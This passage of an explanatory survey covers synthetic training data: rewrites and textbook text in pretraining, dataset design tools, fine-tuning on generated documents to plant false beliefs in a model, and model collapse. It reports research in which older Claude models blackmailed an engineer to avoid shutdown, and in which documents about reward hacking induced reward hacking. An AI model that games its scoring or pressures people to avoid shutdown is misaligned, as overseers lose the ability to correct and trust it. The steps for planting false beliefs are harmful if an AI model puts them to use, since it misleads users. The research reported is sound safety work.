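where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The model picks up the facts in a document along with its style, so it matters where those facts came from. Generated documents draw on three main sources:

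- A *rewrite* presents a real text in another form, such as a web page turned into a list of questions and answers.
- A *textbook-style* text comes from the generating model's own knowledge. The prompt supplies only a topic, a persona or a few keywords.
- An *invented-world* document takes for granted things that are true only in a simulation or a written scenario, like OrgForge's tickets about a Redis outage.

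Developers first used generated documents on a large scale for *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft described phi-1, a small programming model trained partly on textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Pratyush Maini and colleagues had a model rewrite real web pages instead. Rewriting soon became common. According to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, Nvidia rephrased about two trillion tokens of web text for one dataset, Nemotron-CC.

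### Rewrites and textbooks in pretraining

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters. The natural text came from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, which they did not filter for quality. A 7-billion-parameter model turned some of the pages into clear, well-structured prose and others into questions and answers. It also wrote textbook chapters from keywords found in the pages. The researchers mixed each kind with the original web text and measured the loss on texts from other sources. For models with one billion parameters, the results were:

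| Share of generated text | Rewrites | Textbook chapters |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | No clear advantage over web text | Clearly worse than web text |
| 67% | About as good as 33% | Worse than web text |
| 33% | Same loss as web text 5 to 10 times faster, with large amounts of data | Better than web text after about 20 billion tokens |

In a finer search with about 400 models, the best share of clean rewrites was around 30%. The best share of question-and-answer rewrites fell from about 50% to 30% as the models and datasets grew. The best share of textbook chapters was often below 5% in the smaller experiments.

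Kang and colleagues estimated the effect of more data by fitting the curve L(D) = E + B/D^β, where D is the amount of training data and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. Curves fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41%. The researchers then extended the curves to 8 trillion tokens, 40 times the size of their largest run, so those projections are much less certain. The unfiltered web text was also a weak baseline, since some of the benefit of rewriting may come from removing poor text, which a filter could also do.

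Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used a stronger comparison. Their paper is the research version of Hugging Face's *Synthetic Data Playbook*. In the main experiments, they trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and tested them on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reading and reasoning. Models this small get low scores. The best ordinary web dataset, DCLM, which its makers had filtered carefully, gave an average of 13.77 out of 100. The researchers then had a small model rewrite good web pages in four formats:

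| Format of the rewrites | Rewrites only | Half rewrites, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems with solutions | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question and answer | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Step-by-step tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

All four mixtures did better than DCLM, but plainer rewrites did not. Condensed versions scored 13.17 and a Wikipedia-like style scored 13.14. Mixing in web text raised the score of every format, although the gain for maths problems is small enough that it could be due to chance.

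Textbook-style data did poorly here too. Models trained only on Cosmopedia, a large collection of generated textbooks and stories, scored 10.33, while models trained on two existing datasets of rewrites scored about 13.5. The comparison is less controlled than that of Kang and colleagues because different models generated the datasets.

The two studies found different best proportions. When Niklaus and colleagues varied the share of rewrites from 10% to 90%, every mixture beat the baseline, and the best results came at 60% to 80% rather than 30%. One likely reason is that the studies measured different things. Kang and colleagues tested how well a model predicts ordinary text, which requires training on ordinary text. Many benchmarks instead consist of questions about a passage, and the rewrites contain many questions and answers. Rewriting pages as tables raised the score on SQuAD, a reading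 test, by 18.7 points, but lowered it on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 9.25 to 7.66. Niklaus and colleagues warn that data that resembles the tests is not the same as data that is good in general.

Both studies found that the model generating the text does not need to be large. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model produced better training text than a 3-billion-parameter model, but that a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further gain. Niklaus and colleagues found that one billion parameters were enough for most formats. They used a small model, SmolLM2, to produce FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens.

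Models trained on SmolLM2's text scored higher than those trained on Qwen3's, although Qwen3 followed instructions more reliably. In a sample of 1,000 maths problems from each, all of Qwen3's outputs contained a problem and a solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the difference in scores to "template collapse" in Qwen3's text. In a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 Qwen3 outputs began with the same word, "Problem". The greater variety of SmolLM2's text is a plausible explanation, but SmolLM2 had also been trained specifically on rewriting tasks, so its text may have been better in other ways.

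Companies that build datasets report larger gains. *BeyondWeb* (2025), by the data company DatologyAI, reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on its data needed up to 7.7 times less training to match the accuracy of one trained on an open web dataset. Niklaus and colleagues tried two of the BeyondWeb prompts, for continuing and summarising a page, and neither beat DCLM. They did not test the full BeyondWeb mixture, so the results do not contradict each other, but they show how much the reported speedup depends on the dataset chosen for comparison.

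### Planning a dataset with NeMo Data Designer

Developers often want a few thousand examples of one skill, rather than the billions of documents that pretraining needs. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, September 2026) describes Nvidia's open-source tool for making such datasets. The user defines a table in which each column holds one kind of content, such as a topic, a persona or a finished document. Ordinary code fills some columns by choosing values at random with set probabilities, as in *Tag-First*. Language models then write the columns that depend on those values, and further columns hold the results of checks. The user previews a few records and corrects the design before generating the whole dataset.

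One dataset teaches models to turn requests into database queries. Code chooses the industry, the difficulty and a flaw such as dates stored as text. A model then writes the request, the database tables and the query in separate steps. A program checks the query's syntax, and five language-model judges score the result. These checks and scores reduced 300,000 candidates to 96,500. After training, a model's score on BIRD, a test of such queries, rose from 26.8% to 41.8%. Training on 9,949 checked examples of JSON raised accuracy on a test of that format from 80.2% to 86.9%. Both tasks suit the method because code can check much of the answer, which it can't do for a memo or a consultant's report.

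### Teaching a model an invented fact

In pretraining, a false statement in a generated document is an error. *Synthetic document fine-tuning* puts such statements there on purpose, to make an existing model act as if they were true. Researchers use this to study how a model behaves in circumstances they cannot stage directly. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, a project led by Anthropic, proceeded as follows:

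1. They wrote a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the statement is true. In one such world, bakers heat the oven to 450°F instead of 350°F and use frozen butter.
2. A language model reduced the description to key facts.
3. For each fact, the model listed types of document that might mention it, such as news articles, and thought of specific examples of each type.
4. It wrote several documents for each idea and then revised them.
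5. The researchers fine-tuned another model, usually Claude 3.5 Haiku, on about 40,000 of these documents.

They use "belief" to mean behaviour that is consistent with a statement in many situations, and leave open whether language models have beliefs in a fuller sense. Their direct tests include multiple-choice and open questions about the fact. In the strictest test, they show the model both the true and the false description and ask which is more likely to be correct.

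Most of the invented facts passed these tests, but the most implausible ones failed at least one. After training on documents about a world where gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, the model used the false law to solve a physics problem. But when it saw descriptions of both laws, it identified the correct one.

Wang and colleagues found that a model learned about events after its original training roughly as well from generated documents as from real news. The two sets of documents covered the same events and had equal numbers of tokens.

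For teaching a fact, agreement between documents seems to matter more than whether each one could pass for a real article. Wang and colleagues first reported that revising the documents greatly strengthened the belief. Two months later, they discovered that the model writing the first drafts had never received the universe context, so the drafts sometimes contradicted it. After they fixed this, revision helped only modestly. Models had rated the revised documents as more consistent with the invented world but *less* realistic than the drafts.

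#### Indirect questions and challenges

A model may repeat a fact when asked about it but fail to use it elsewhere. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Believe It or Not* by teaching 24 false facts, one at a time, to Llama 3.3 70B. They mixed 40,000 generated documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a marker at the start of each generated document. Without these two measures, the model tended to mention the false fact in unrelated answers.

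For the oven temperature, the indirect tests included:

- writing the program for a smart oven
- describing the safety rules about temperature in a commercial kitchen
- estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at the temperature they run at.

The researchers compared document training with two alternatives. The first was stating the fact in the prompt, using the most effective of 20 persuasive versions. The second was AlphaEdit, which directly changes selected weights in the model. AlphaEdit mostly failed the indirect tests, while prompting and document training both did well.

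When the researchers challenged the models, those that had only received the fact in a prompt often gave it up, while those trained on documents mostly kept to it unless it contradicted basic knowledge of the world. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the fact for four turns.

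Slocum and colleagues also tested the models with *probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate whether it represents a statement as true. Probes trained on general knowledge classified many of the invented facts as true. In a harder test, the researchers taught one model 20 false and 20 true facts and trained probes to tell the two groups apart. These probes correctly classified most false facts that were not in their training data and failed only on some of the most plausible ones. A model can thus act on an invented fact while still representing it differently from a real one.

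On the indirect tests, Slocum and colleagues found that training on varied documents carried over to related questions better than training on paraphrases of the universe context. Wang and colleagues had found that paraphrases worked about as well as varied documents, but they used the test that presents both descriptions side by side. Repetition may be enough to make a model prefer one description to another, but the model may need examples from many settings to use the fact in a new task.

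#### Side effects and a version with many facts

Training on invented facts can affect a model's other knowledge. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a model with 3 billion parameters also changed its answers about unrelated facts. A model with 8 billion parameters changed these answers less, but did not always apply the invented facts to related questions.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid a separate round of training for each fact. They trained one small model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by a tag stating the relevant fact. They then put a new fact in the tag and asked simple questions. The share of answers that relied on the new fact without mentioning the tag rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The model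 gave in to challenges more easily than models trained on a single fact, but it kept more of its ability to tell real places and things from fictional ones, which training on a single fact had damaged.

### Documents about the model itself

Such documents can also describe the model that trains on them. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on texts that discuss whether Claude games the scoring of its tasks. The texts contained no demonstrations of this behaviour, but training on them made it more or less frequent, depending on their content. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

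Anthropic has since used this effect to improve its models' behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) begins with a test in which an AI system learns from fictional company emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Older Claude models often blackmailed the engineer. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the models' safety training, mostly ordinary chats, did not cover situations where a model acts on its own, so the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

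They therefore generated documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, split them into several thousand subtypes, and wrote several documents for each. A new instance of Claude then revised them. In the prompts, they banned common names such as Chen and Sarah to reduce repetition, and discouraged dates and named authors because these could introduce contradictions. OrgForge instead uses an event log to keep such details consistent.

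Kutasov and colleagues also generated stories in which AI characters behave well and explain their decisions. Few of the stories related to blackmail. Training on a large set of constitution documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents lowered the rates of blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers do not know which features of the stories matter, and suggest that any stories about kind, ethical AI might work.

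Models learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from the same information written as questions and answers. The advantage was clear for factual questions and smaller for open-ended ones. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model learns facts about the world mostly from documents and learns how to use them from chats.

Other experiments used chats. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on average in three fictional tests (blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime) after different kinds of training:

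| Training chats | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI resists temptation in situations like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same situations, with better explanations of its reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | about 85 million | about 1% |
| The AI advises a *user* who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

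The result for the advice chats is the most encouraging because they were the least similar to the tests. In a separate, broader assessment, models trained on them also behaved better than models trained on the test-like situations. The chats' quality depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and without it the misconduct rate was 19%.

Training for good behaviour can also have a narrow effect. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on situations similar to the tests improved test scores but not the results of separate audits. Even with the better methods, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* similarly reports that training on conversations with a political slant had less influence on answers to questions further from the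 training topics.

### Documents written by interacting agents

In the experiments above, a model wrote each document from a web page, a topic or a shared description. No group of agents worked together to produce them. MATRIX's simulated society supplied questions and answers rather than documents. Kang and colleagues note that their results may not apply to other kinds of generated text, such as dialogues.

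The findings about invented facts are probably the ones that apply best to a simulated company's archive because, like the training sets of Wang and colleagues, it contains many different documents that treat the same events as fact. A model trained on the archive could start to treat Acme Corp as a real company, which would be useful in an experiment about that company but a fault in a general assistant. Adding ordinary web text and marking the simulated documents should reduce this risk, as it did for Slocum and colleagues. However, a simulated archive repeats each event much less than Wang and colleagues' training sets did. They used about 40,000 documents for one invented world and found that more documents strengthened the belief, whereas OrgForge's entire run produced 4,788 artifacts about thousands of events. Most individual events in such an archive may therefore have little effect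 on the model.

The mixing proportions are harder to apply to agents' documents. The figures of 30% and 60% to 80% are for rewrites, which take their information from real pages. Agents' memos and reports combine invented events with what the model already knows about business, so they are closer to textbook-style text, which worked best in smaller amounts. They may also suffer from template collapse if every report follows the same outline.

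Researchers also do not know whether interaction between agents makes documents better training material. A direct test would use one event log to produce two archives of equal length, one written by interacting agents and the other by a single model given the same facts. Researchers could then train one copy of a model on each archive and compare the copies on real company documents. If the copies did equally well, developers who want only training text could skip the simulated meetings.

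## What happens when models train on the output of earlier models

In most of the training runs described so far, an existing model writes the data once and another model learns from it. The process can also repeat. A company might train a support assistant on simulated calls, use that assistant in the next batch of simulations, and train its successor on the new calls. Developers may also repeat it unintentionally when they collect training data from web pages that earlier models wrote. Researchers call each round of generating data and training on it a *generation*.

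*Model collapse* is the worsening that can build up over generations of models trained on the output of earlier ones. Researchers define it differently, so whether a particular model counts as collapsed often depends on the definition.

### Competing definitions of model collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. They include:

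- Vanishing variance: the model's outputs become more alike, until it produces almost the same thing every time.
- Lost rare cases: the model still produces common cases but no longer produces unusual ones.
- Rising test error: the model gets worse at predicting real data. Some papers count any increase, others only a severe one or one that continues without limit.
- Invented content: the model produces things that would never occur in the real data.
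- Weaker scaling: additional data improves the model less than real data would.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) uses another definition, under which a model has collapsed if its error is much larger than that of a model trained on the same amount of real data.

Researchers disagree about what counts as model collapse, and two groups have drawn opposite conclusions from the same chart. In 2023, Sina Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly trained an image generator on a mixture of real photographs and its own pictures of faces. Its measured error doubled by the fifth generation and then stayed level. Alemohammad's group called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, cited the chart as evidence that the model had avoided collapse, because the error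 had stopped rising. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition of collapse.

### Two cases that can be worked out by hand

Suppose a simulator draws the length of each support call from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². It produces n calls. A program then fits a new normal distribution to those calls, discards the old one and repeats the process. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the mean and variance that make the n observed calls most probable. The fitted mean is the sample average x̄, and the fitted variance is the average squared distance from x̄. The squared distances are related by

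Σ(xᵢ − μ)² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² + n(x̄ − μ)².

On average, the left side is nσ² and the last term is σ², so the remaining term is (n − 1)σ². Dividing by n gives an expected fitted variance of (1 − 1/n)σ². Each generation multiplies the expected variance by the same factor, so after t generations

E[σ_t²] = (1 − 1/n)^t σ₀².

With 100 calls per generation, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations. With 10,000 calls, 99% is left.

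Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias in the variance estimate, so the expected variance stays at σ₀². But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that the variance in any one run still goes to zero with probability 1. The average over many runs stays the same only because a few runs end up with a very large variance. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should study single runs, because developers usually train a large model only once.

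The fitted mean also drifts, shifting each generation by a random amount with variance σ_t²/n. With the corrected formula, the expected squared drift after t generations is tσ₀²/n, which grows without limit. With maximum likelihood, the shifts shrink along with the variance, and the expected squared drift never exceeds σ₀². The simulator fitted by maximum likelihood therefore collapses if collapse means vanishing variance, but not if it means an error that grows without limit.

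Rare cases can disappear much sooner. Suppose one type of complaint has a probability of 0.001 and each generation contains 1,000 calls. The chance that a generation has no complaints of this type is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the next simulator copies the observed frequencies, it gives the type a probability of zero, and the type can never return. A sample of 5,000 calls reduces the chance to 0.7%, but the risk recurs in every generation.

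If this continues, eventually only one type of complaint remains. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this takes a very long time with large datasets, because the expected number of generations grows in proportion to the sample size. Taken literally, their calculation implies that people could train trillions of models on today's stock of text before they noticed. That is a strong argument against fears of total collapse, but the complaint type with a probability of 0.001 could still disappear after one generation of 1,000 calls.

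A language model gives every possible text some probability, so a complaint type missing from its training data could reappear. Developers can also prevent this particular loss by having ordinary code draw complaint types from a fixed list, as *Tag-First* does with personal attributes.

### The 2024 experiment in *Nature*

The paper by Shumailov and colleagues appeared in *Nature* and made model collapse widely known. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model begins to lose rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output has little resemblance to the original data and often much less variance. They name three sources of error that can accumulate:

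- A finite sample leaves out some of the original information.
- The model may be unable to represent the data exactly. A single bell curve, for example, cannot reproduce data with two peaks.
- The training procedure may not find the best version of the model.

For the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. This reduced its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, from 115 to 34. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, gave the model each block, and had it generate the next 64 tokens. These continuations formed a new dataset of the same size, which they used to fine-tune the next model. They ran the experiment five times.

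Models trained without any of the original articles clearly became worse at predicting real text. In a second version, the researchers added a random 10% of the original data in every generation, and performance fell only slightly. The models in the second version also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference.

One prompt was about the architecture of English church towers. The original model continued it with a paragraph about churches that had some errors. By generation 5, the continuation had become a list of languages, and by generation 9, a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. To test whether such repetition caused the decline, the researchers penalised repeated words, but the later models then performed even worse.

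Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with beam search, which probably sped up the decline. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing words at random, so it tends to leave out unusual text. In later experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, errors also rose faster when the models favoured likely words more strongly.

Even in this case, whether the models collapsed depends on the definition of collapse. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the charts in a 2023 version of the work show perplexity rising at first, then falling and settling 12.5% to 50% above its starting level, so the error did not grow without limit. But later models also produced text that the original model would almost never have written, which counts as collapse if the term means inventing content.

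### Replacing data and keeping it

In both cases worked by hand, each generation's data replaced all the earlier data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied the effect of keeping the real data and adding each new synthetic batch to it.

The difference is easiest to see with a simulator that estimates one number, such as the average length of a call. Let Y_t be the estimate in generation t. The next batch of simulated calls has average Y_t + U, where U is random noise with variance v. If the new batch replaces the old data, its average becomes the next estimate, so each generation adds the full noise and the variance of the estimate after t generations is tv.

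If the developer keeps all the data, the batch for generation t makes up only 1/t of the total. The new estimate is

Y_t = Y_{t−1} + U_t / t,

so this batch adds only v/t² to the variance. The total is v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²), which never exceeds vπ²/6, or about 1.64v.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same pattern for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. With T examples per generation and noise of variance σ², the error in generation n is

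- replacing: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n
- keeping: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n²).

Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had derived the formula for replacement earlier. A control case separates the value of old data from the value of having more data. In this case, the developer discards the old data but generates a larger dataset each time, so that its size matches what a developer who kept everything would have. The table gives the error as a multiple of that of the first model, which trained only on real data:

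| Generation | Data replaced | Replaced with ever larger datasets | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Larger synthetic datasets only slow the growth of the error. Keeping the data from all earlier generations stops it, even though real examples make up only 1% of the total by generation 100. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the π²/6 limit to other kinds of statistical models.

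The limit does not mean that the synthetic data helped. A developer who ignored every synthetic batch and kept using the first model would have an error of 1, which is better than any later value in the table. Ten batches of real data would have reduced the error to about 0.1, roughly a fifteenth of the 1.55 in generation 10. Three definitions therefore give these verdicts on the regression results:

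| Definition of collapse | Data replaced | All data kept |
|---|---|---|
| Any increase over the first model's error | Collapse | Collapse |
| An error that grows without limit | Collapse | No collapse |
| A much larger error than with the same amount of real data | Collapse | Collapse |

#### Tests with stories and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each generation, the latest model wrote as many stories as the original collection contained, and the researchers trained a new model from scratch. When the new stories replaced the old ones, test error rose for every model size and setting, and after eight generations one model was writing phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". Test error stayed the same or fell when the researchers kept all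 the stories.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data in this experiment was synthetic. The results show how far later models moved away from the starting collection, but not how well they would have preserved human writing. Models that trained on all the stories also received more training steps. However, in a control similar to the setup in the middle column of the table, models trained on larger sets of new stories still got worse, though more slowly.

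Keeping the data worked less well for an image generator trained on photographs of faces. Its error still rose, though slowly. Its pictures continued to vary in major features such as gender, but they seemed to have lost details such as glasses and accessories. A developer who measured only the average error could easily miss this loss.

### When keeping the data is not enough

The π²/6 result does not apply to every kind of model. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) looked for the conditions under which keeping the data works for maximum likelihood in general. The main condition is smoothness, meaning that a small change in the model's parameters changes its predictions only a little. Under these conditions, later models stay close to the truth even as the share of real data approaches zero, as long as each generation adds enough samples. The required number grows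 slowly with the number of generations.

They also constructed models that break the conditions and collapse quickly. In one example, all the real data lies between 0 and 1, and the first fitted model is almost perfect. It gives values between 2 and 3 a tiny probability, but its output still has a fair chance of including one. The next model can place an extremely narrow peak on that value. The peak makes the value look so probable that maximum likelihood selects this model, and its predictions are far from the truth even though all the original data is still in the training set.

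Barzilai and Shamir call these examples artificial and believe that neural networks mostly meet the proof's conditions, at least approximately. This makes that kind of sudden collapse unlikely in language models. However, the proof also assumes that training finds a suitable best fit, and training a large network does not guarantee this.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) raises a different objection. In its setting, the total amount of data grows without limit, but a fixed share of it comes from a source that differs from the real data. The damage then remains unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. A simple average shows why. Suppose 1% of N samples come from a generator whose mean is wrong by one standard deviation σ. The average of the whole dataset is then wrong by 0.01σ however large N is, and the expected squared error is about

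σ²/N + (0.01σ)².

With 10,000 samples, the two terms are equal, so the synthetic data doubles the error. With a million, the error is about 100 times as large as it would be with real data alone. The absolute error still falls as the dataset grows, but never below 0.0001σ².

*Strong Model Collapse* is consistent with the result about keeping data because it uses a much higher standard. Gerstgrasser and colleagues start with a fixed amount of real data, so no later model could have reached zero error anyway. *Strong Model Collapse* compares training on the mixture with training on a growing supply of real data. It also predicts that synthetic data harms larger models more, up to the size at which a model can fit its training data exactly. Beyond that size, larger models can be more robust.

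Experiments with language models have not settled how small a share of synthetic data can be harmful. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which only 1% synthetic data harmed a small GPT-2 model trained on children's stories. They also compared rewrites with textbook-style text and found that the type of synthetic text matters as well as its share. A theory that treats all synthetic data as one category cannot account for this difference.

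#### Fresh real data in every generation

Developers can also add new real data in each generation. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, studied this case when nobody knows which examples are real. Over t generations, the variance of an estimated average falls in proportion to 1/t if at most half of each new batch is synthetic, and to 1/t^(2(1 − α)) if the synthetic share α is larger. Ten times as many generations therefore reduce the variance by 90% in the first case, but by only about 37% when α is 90%.

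The limit is also half in a simple classification task, where a program has to find the threshold between two groups of numbers. If an earlier model supplied more than half of the labels, a program that always chooses the threshold with the fewest errors can stop improving. Amin and colleagues designed other algorithms that learn the right answer with any amount of contamination. They did not consider how much computation these algorithms need, so their work proves that learning is possible but does not yet offer a practical method.

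*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) makes a similar calculation for diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images. If a share α of each generation's data is fresh and real, and the training errors are small, the effect of an error from m generations ago is multiplied by (1 − α)^(2m). After ten generations, about 12% of an error's original effect remains with 10% fresh data, and about a millionth remains with 50%.

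Khelifa and colleagues also ran 20 generations with artificial data that formed several clusters. The clusters stayed stable with 90% fresh data and became somewhat blurred with 50%, while with 10% the points gradually spread out. Collapse can therefore make output more scattered instead of more uniform, and a test for falling variance alone would miss this.

### Checks as a source of outside information

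A model that trains only on its own output receives no new information about the world. Checking the output can add some, for example when code compares a simulated booking with the correct one. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that selecting generated data with a verifier can prevent collapse.

Suppose a share p of the generated examples is correct, and the verifier accepts a share a of the correct ones and a share b of the wrong ones. The correct share of the accepted data is

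pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

If 60% of the generated examples are correct, and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones, about 93% of the accepted examples will be correct. If the verifier accepts correct and wrong examples at the same rate, the share stays at 60%, however strict the verifier is. A verifier therefore does not have to be able to write correct examples itself, but it must accept them at a higher rate than wrong ones. A model that checks its own work may fail this requirement for the mistakes it makes most confidently.

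Filtering can also speed up the loss of rare cases. In the earlier example, it turned an equal mix of clear and vague customers into a ratio of 2 to 1 in favor of clear ones. If the next simulator reproduces that mix and the filter stays the same, the ratio becomes 4 to 1 in the second generation. By the fifth it is 32 to 1, and vague customers make up only 3% of the data. All the saved conversations may be correct, so checking correctness would not reveal the change. Developers can prevent it by setting a quota for each kind of customer.

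#### KITE and uneven skills

An average score can also hide a loss of ability. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B on accumulated synthetic maths problems. They then used a method from educational testing that estimates which skills a student has mastered, based on their right and wrong answers. The model had improved at some skills that were already strong, such as solving problems about money, but had become worse at weaker ones, such as algebra and scheduling.

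Their method, KITE, tries to reverse this pattern:

1. It identifies the model's weak skills from its mistakes.
2. The model writes new questions about those skills. The program raises the probability of less likely words so that the questions vary more.
3. The model answers each question several times. KITE keeps questions on which its plausible answers differ to a moderate degree, because these are neither too easy nor far too hard.
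4. A stronger external model checks and corrects the answers.
5. The researchers train the original model again on all the data collected so far.

The table shows average scores on four tests of maths, science and general knowledge for two small models:

| Training data | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 59.5% |
| Human data | 71.9% | 60.7% |
| Self-Instruct, an earlier method | 71.5% | 60.0% |
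| KITE | 72.9% | 61.5% |

KITE did best, but its lead over human data was only about one percentage point. Even the older method slightly improved the average, so collapse would not show in these scores alone. Every method that Luo and colleagues compared used the external model. This makes the comparison fairer, but the results provide little evidence about models that improve without outside help.

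### Models that learn from each other

Several models often contribute to one dataset. A company may use different models to simulate customers and support workers, and a web crawl contains text from many systems. Wu and colleagues represent such arrangements as a network with an arrow from each model to every model that learns from it. Real data and models that no longer change are the stable sources in this network.

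In one of Wu and colleagues' networks, model A trains only on its own output, and model B trains on A's output and a stable source. Model C trains only on stable sources, and model D trains only on C's output. All the models discard their old data in every generation. A collapses, and so does B, because A has no connection to a stable source and keeps adding errors to B's data. C and D do not collapse, although D never sees real data directly. Wu and colleagues define collapse by comparing each model with one trained on the same amount of real data.

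The result helps explain why training a student on a fixed teacher's output can work. The teacher may be wrong, but its errors do not grow from one generation to the next. Most of the training projects described earlier used a fixed teacher, including APIGen-MT, in which GPT-4o played the assistant throughout. Errors can grow if a company replaces the teacher with its latest student after every round. The theorems cover linear regression and a broad class of statistical models, so their precise conditions may not hold for large language models.

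### Detecting collapse and synthetic text

#### SIGMA

Developers can look for narrowing output before test scores fall. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, propose a measure based on text embeddings. They put the embeddings into a matrix M and calculate the eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_m of MMᵀ. As in the Vendi score, each eigenvalue indicates how much the texts vary in one direction. The measure is

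log det(MMᵀ) = Σ log λⱼ.

If the texts stop varying in even one direction, that direction's eigenvalue approaches zero and the sum falls sharply. The Vendi score gives little weight to small eigenvalues, so it reacts much less when a minor kind of variation disappears. SIGMA estimates the value for a large collection from a sample. It needs only the model's output, so developers can apply it to a model whose weights they cannot see. SIGMA measures the spread of the texts, not their accuracy, so output that became more scattered, as in the experiment by Khelifa and colleagues, could still score well.

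#### Losing variables before training

Damage can also occur before the final training step. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, studied what happens when a program first selects the most relevant variables and then trains a model on them. One dataset contained 4,088 measurements of gene activity for each of only 71 samples. When earlier models supplied the labels, the program's selection gradually moved away from the variables it chose with real labels. Predictions got worse even when the final model trained on real labels, because it could no longer use the discarded variables.

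Keeping all the data helps only if the combined labels still rank the relevant variables above the irrelevant ones. If that order has reversed, more data makes the program more likely to select the wrong variables. Keeping a fixed share of real labels partly protects the ranking, but the sample does not grow, so the selection does not become more precise.

#### Screening a collection with SynthSentry

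Developers who collect text from many sources may not know how much of it came from a model. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, estimate this for a whole collection before training. They measure three properties that tend to be lower in generated text or fall off more steeply:

- the variety of words
- the frequency of rare word sequences
- how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each text is.

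If f contains the three values for a new collection, and μ and Σ are their averages and covariances in older human text, the score is

s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)).

The score is a collection's distance from normal human text, adjusted for how much each property usually varies and how the properties are related. A collection with a high score may contain synthetic text or just naturally repetitive text, such as contracts, medical records or program code. Myakala and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each field. Their first method produced four times as many false alarms as intended, but a corrected version came close to the target.

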